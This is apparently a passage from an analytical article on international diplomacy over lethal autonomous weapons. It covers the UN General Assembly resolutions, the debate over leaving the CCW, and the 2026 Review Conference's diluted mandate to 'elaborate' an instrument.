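On 5 October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called for a binding instrument by 2026. "Setting clear international red lines will benefit all States", they said, according to Computer Weekly. Less than a month later the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons. Egypt's representative said in the debate that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First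 Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

The full Assembly has since adopted three resolutions. The votes below are in favour, against and abstaining.

| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | Notable opponents | What it set in motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11, 22 December 2023 | Russia, India | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
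| 79/62 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15, 2 December 2024 | Russia, North Korea | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 80/57 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7, 1 December 2025 | Russia, United States | A call to complete the GGE's elements "with a view to future negotiations" |

China, Israel and Türkiye abstained on the 2023 resolution. The most important change was that the United States, which had not opposed either of the first two resolutions, voted against the third.

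The 2025 consultations opened on 12 May and lasted two days. Guterres and Spoljaric were among the opening speakers, and the programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* included sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions. In his briefing to the meeting, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, In den Bosch said that such initiatives could raise subjects for which the GGE had no mandate or too little time. The consultations could not take decisions about a treaty, but some of their wider concerns appear in the UN General Assembly's next resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), in which states affirmed that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons and warned of an arms race and of proliferation to armed groups.

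The same resolution stressed the urgency of dealing with autonomous weapons in the context of the CCW and asked the CCW's parties in Geneva, not the Assembly, to finish the elements. A government could vote for all three resolutions without committing itself to a treaty, which helps to explain the large majorities.

By March 2026, In den Bosch was saying that states would realistically miss the Secretary-General's deadline, ThePrint reported. Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August, a week before the GGE's final session. They called the group's work "an ideal basis" for negotiations and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", a phrase quoted in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

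In autumn 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was seven more than in the committee a year earlier. The full Assembly does not appear to have voted by 5 December.

### Should the talks leave the CCW?

The Assembly could also adopt a treaty itself, as it did in 2013 when it passed the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the conference that negotiated it. States can also negotiate without the UN. When CCW talks failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel mines, Canada led a separate process that ended in a treaty in 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, leading to a 2008 treaty that bans them. Stop Killer Robots wants negotiations by any available route and says that those who "still value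 international law" should go ahead if others refuse.

Several governments, including some that do not oppose a treaty, warned the preparatory committee against moving the talks. South Africa wanted a clear negotiating mandate but thought that doing so would deepen divisions. South Korea wanted all the major states in the process, and India warned against parallel sets of rules. In den Bosch had told the New York consultations that he preferred a slower consensus "with everybody on board" to a quick fix with little support from the main military powers.

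Both sides can cite the two earlier treaties. The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither, yet the ICRC counts both among the successes of arms control. But European states have recently left the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia, which never joined it. Singapore described this danger, which is probably greater with autonomous weapons because many governments expect to need them.

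But the CCW would not remove this danger, because its protocols bind only the states that accept them. Russia could take part in negotiating a protocol on LAWS, use its veto to weaken it and then decline to join. The CCW's advantage is that the main military powers still take part in its talks, which in September produced a description of the weapons that they all accepted. If those powers will not accept binding rules in any forum, treaty supporters gain little by giving them a veto over the text.

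It is unclear whether enough states would leave. The 42 signatories of Brazil's statement offered to negotiate "within the CCW", and Germany and Italy repeated in September that it was the right forum. Brazil called the CCW the best path but said states could not postpone a protocol indefinitely.

Article 8 of the convention offers an intermediate route, which Panama told the preparatory committee it would be interesting to explore. Any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and the Secretary-General then asks all the others for their views. If a majority (currently 65 parties) agrees, he must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. In principle, the 70 parties ready to negotiate could secure a conference over Russian and American objections. However, the conference would have to adopt the protocol the way states adopted the convention itself, by consensus, so a single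 state might still be able to block it. It is also unclear whether all 70 would support a conference that the main military powers opposed.

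## What the Seventh Review Conference decided

The review conference followed both of the GGE's recommendations. The parties endorsed the elements and decided by consensus how the work should continue. Endorsing the text was the smaller step because it committed nobody to a treaty. Governments came to Geneva on 16 November 2026 with incompatible positions on what the group should write next and whether the result should be binding.

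### The rival mandates

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to move fastest. In a working paper of 13 November, they asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents. The seven states argued that the remaining points should be settled in negotiations rather than in another round of discussion. The timetable was optimistic, since the GGE had needed 30 days over three years to agree on a text without legal force.

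A slower proposal would have had the group meet for 15 days a year and submit a draft protocol by the 2028 annual meeting. It became the main hope of the treaty's supporters. Løvold reports that a clear majority backed it early in the week, while about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries, also submitted a paper calling for urgent work on a binding instrument.

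In its paper of 4 November, the United States proposed a five-year mandate for a non-binding text. It argued that governments could revise such a text easily as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratifications. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on LAWS. The point about revision is fair, since protocols are slow to amend. The point about speed is weaker, because the first version of the text was due only at the end of 2029, about a year after the slower protocol proposal would have produced a draft, although ratification would then have taken more time.

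| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft to the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Slower protocol proposal | A new protocol | Draft to the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report to the 2031 review conference | 10 a year |
| Mandate as adopted | An instrument whose legal nature is open | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

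### The dispute over observers

Before the parties could take up any of these proposals, they had to settle who was allowed to speak, an issue Russia had been raising for years. In *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, Varella (2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia would agree to confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted the participation of observers. The parties met informally for three days instead. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, which left little time for the dispute, and Reaching Critical Will reports the president's assurance that the short format set no precedent for later meetings.

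The dispute resumed on 12 and 13 November 2026, when the parties to two existing protocols, on explosive remnants of war and on mines and booby-traps, held their annual meetings. Both ended without an agenda. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reports that Russia wanted observers to speak only in a single segment at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". The whole segment would stop if any party complained that an observer had broken this condition.

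Russia's target was the European Union, an observer since 1995, which has often used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. The Russian delegate accused it of abusing its status to "politicise the discussion". The conditions would have allowed a single delegation to silence the ICRC and the campaigners along with the EU. They would not have kept the war out of the discussion, because all 27 EU members belong to the CCW and can condemn it in their own names. Ireland, speaking as holder of the EU Council presidency, called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany said they would upend the powers of the conference president. The United States, the United Kingdom and Panama also objected.

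Diplomats failed to find a compromise over the weekend. On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda at the opening session, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted the agenda or the rules of procedure. They were still able to discuss the mandate for the rest of the week, largely because no delegation objected to continuing without either.

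To reach this outcome, the parties went without the full declaration and review that a review conference is meant to produce. They adopted only a set of decisions, with oral amendments. 日本時事新聞, citing the final document, reports that they could not formally review how the treaty was working. They also failed to agree on the preamble of a final declaration and left it out. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) says the conference adopted a final declaration, but it was published on Friday afternoon, before the scheduled close and some twelve hours before the parties adopted anything. The account based on the final document is therefore more reliable.

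### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

On Tuesday Pakistan's delegate said the conference faced "one defining decision" on which the credibility of the convention depended. The majority then had a concrete proposal for a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening all of its operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed. Delegations had proposed "consider and formulate", the verbs of the 2023 mandate, as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". They had also proposed that the new text should mainly clarify or codify existing law and add rules only "where necessary".

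The most detailed account of the last two days is by Løvold, who works for Lex International, an organisation that campaigns for a treaty. Much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, and some of what he writes about motives comes from talk in the corridors. His account of the sequence of drafts is more reliable and is consistent with other outlets' reporting.

On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed sure what this was or how it would fit under the CCW. The Russian head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing the delegation to agree to any negotiations. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters story, describes Russia repeatedly raising objections and proposing small amendments, and Russian and American delegates crowding round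 the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, as the six o'clock deadline approached. One diplomat thought positions were converging, while another called them "very, very entrenched". By then Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose government had asked for a protocol within a year, was urging delegates not to leave "with empty hands".

The supporters of a treaty made concessions through the night. The "framework protocol" became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with no commitment that any of it would be binding. Russia still refused it, reportedly because of both "negotiate" and "prohibitions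 and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The parties adopted the result before dawn on Saturday 21 November.

Accounts differ on who blocked formal negotiations. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names Russia. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, and Ziegler reproduces a report that singles out the American opposition. The final document does not identify any state as responsible. The most likely explanation is that the two governments influenced the outcome at different stages. Both had worked to weaken the text by Thursday, and the American paper of 4 November makes it unlikely that the United States would have accepted a mandate for a protocol. But the two o'clock version left the legal form open, and only Russia is reported to have objected to that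 version.

### What the new mandate requires

The group must now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", again without prejudging its nature. The 2023 mandate required it only to "formulate" a "set of elements of an instrument". The change of object matters more than the change of verb, because the group now has to turn the September elements into a complete text. The parties had already told the GGE to "elaborate" in 2021, but only "possible measures". The verb does not exclude a treaty either. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, created a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted that convention in 2024.

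The instrument is to specify the principles and requirements of international humanitarian law that apply to lethal autonomous weapons systems, and how states should carry them out. To write it, the experts are to examine three questions: how existing law applies, what measures would help states implement it, and whether the law needs codifying and developing. These correspond closely to the positions governments already hold. A delegation that thinks existing law is sufficient can focus on the first question, one that prefers guidelines can focus on the second, and one that wants new prohibitions can focus on the third. That made the mandate acceptable to everyone, but it also means the parties have not agreed on what kind of rules the group should write.

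The most important new instruction is that the group's report must include recommendations on the nature and form of the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. In den Bosch had kept this question out of the previous round. The next chair can postpone it only until the group writes its report.

The GGE will meet for ten days in each of 2027 and 2028, with the 2027 sessions on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September. 日本時事新聞 reports that a year's ten days will cost an estimated $348,700 and that the parties also agreed to add a full-time post to the small unit that supports the convention. The chair will brief the annual meeting of 10–12 November 2027, and the group will report to the annual meeting of 2028. Supporters of the slower protocol proposal had wanted the 2028 deadline, while the United States had wanted this number of days. The GGE will have a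 larger task than it had with the elements, and two-thirds as many days to do it.

### Was it progress?

The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament", in a release that Ziegler reproduces. The ministry was praising a conference chaired by one of its own ambassadors, Thöni. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, also spoke of a "significant achievement", but she acknowledged that one could see the glass as half full or half empty, because Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes both remarks.

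The favourable view has better support than the tone of official statements. The conference could not adopt its own agenda and came close to ending with nothing, and without a new mandate the GGE would have had no task after its September report. Instead, every party, including Russia and the United States, has endorsed the elements and accepted that the next product is an instrument and that the group must consider a binding protocol as one of its possible forms. The mandate also keeps the main military powers in the talks, which 日本時事新聞 considers in Japan's interest.

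In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), published before the conference, the ICRC had asked states to use the meeting to launch negotiations for a new protocol. On 21 November it regretted that they had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, though it took some comfort from the overwhelming majority that had spoken in favour. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, complained that they had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year".

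Tegmark's description is too harsh, since the group has to write something and deliver it by a deadline. Some headlines were harsher still. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying the Guardian, reports that the talks collapsed just before five in the morning. That is accurate for the attempt to get a negotiating mandate, the subject of the story, but a reader who saw only the word "collapse" would not know that the talks resume in March.

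The critics are right that deadlock helps the governments that don't want binding rules, because only those that do want them need everyone else's agreement. Any party can keep a recommendation for a protocol out of the GGE's report, and will have a second chance to block one at the 2028 annual meeting. If the experts finish a text but cannot agree on its form, supporters of a treaty will have no protocol, while the United States may well have something close to the voluntary guidance it asked for. Russia could accept either result, since it is content for the GGE to remain a place for discussion.

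A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have made a protocol the agreed goal of the talks. Opponents could still have vetoed the result, but rejecting a protocol they had agreed to negotiate would have been more awkward than declining to recommend one. The majority gave up that advantage between Friday afternoon and two in the morning, before Russia forced the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate".
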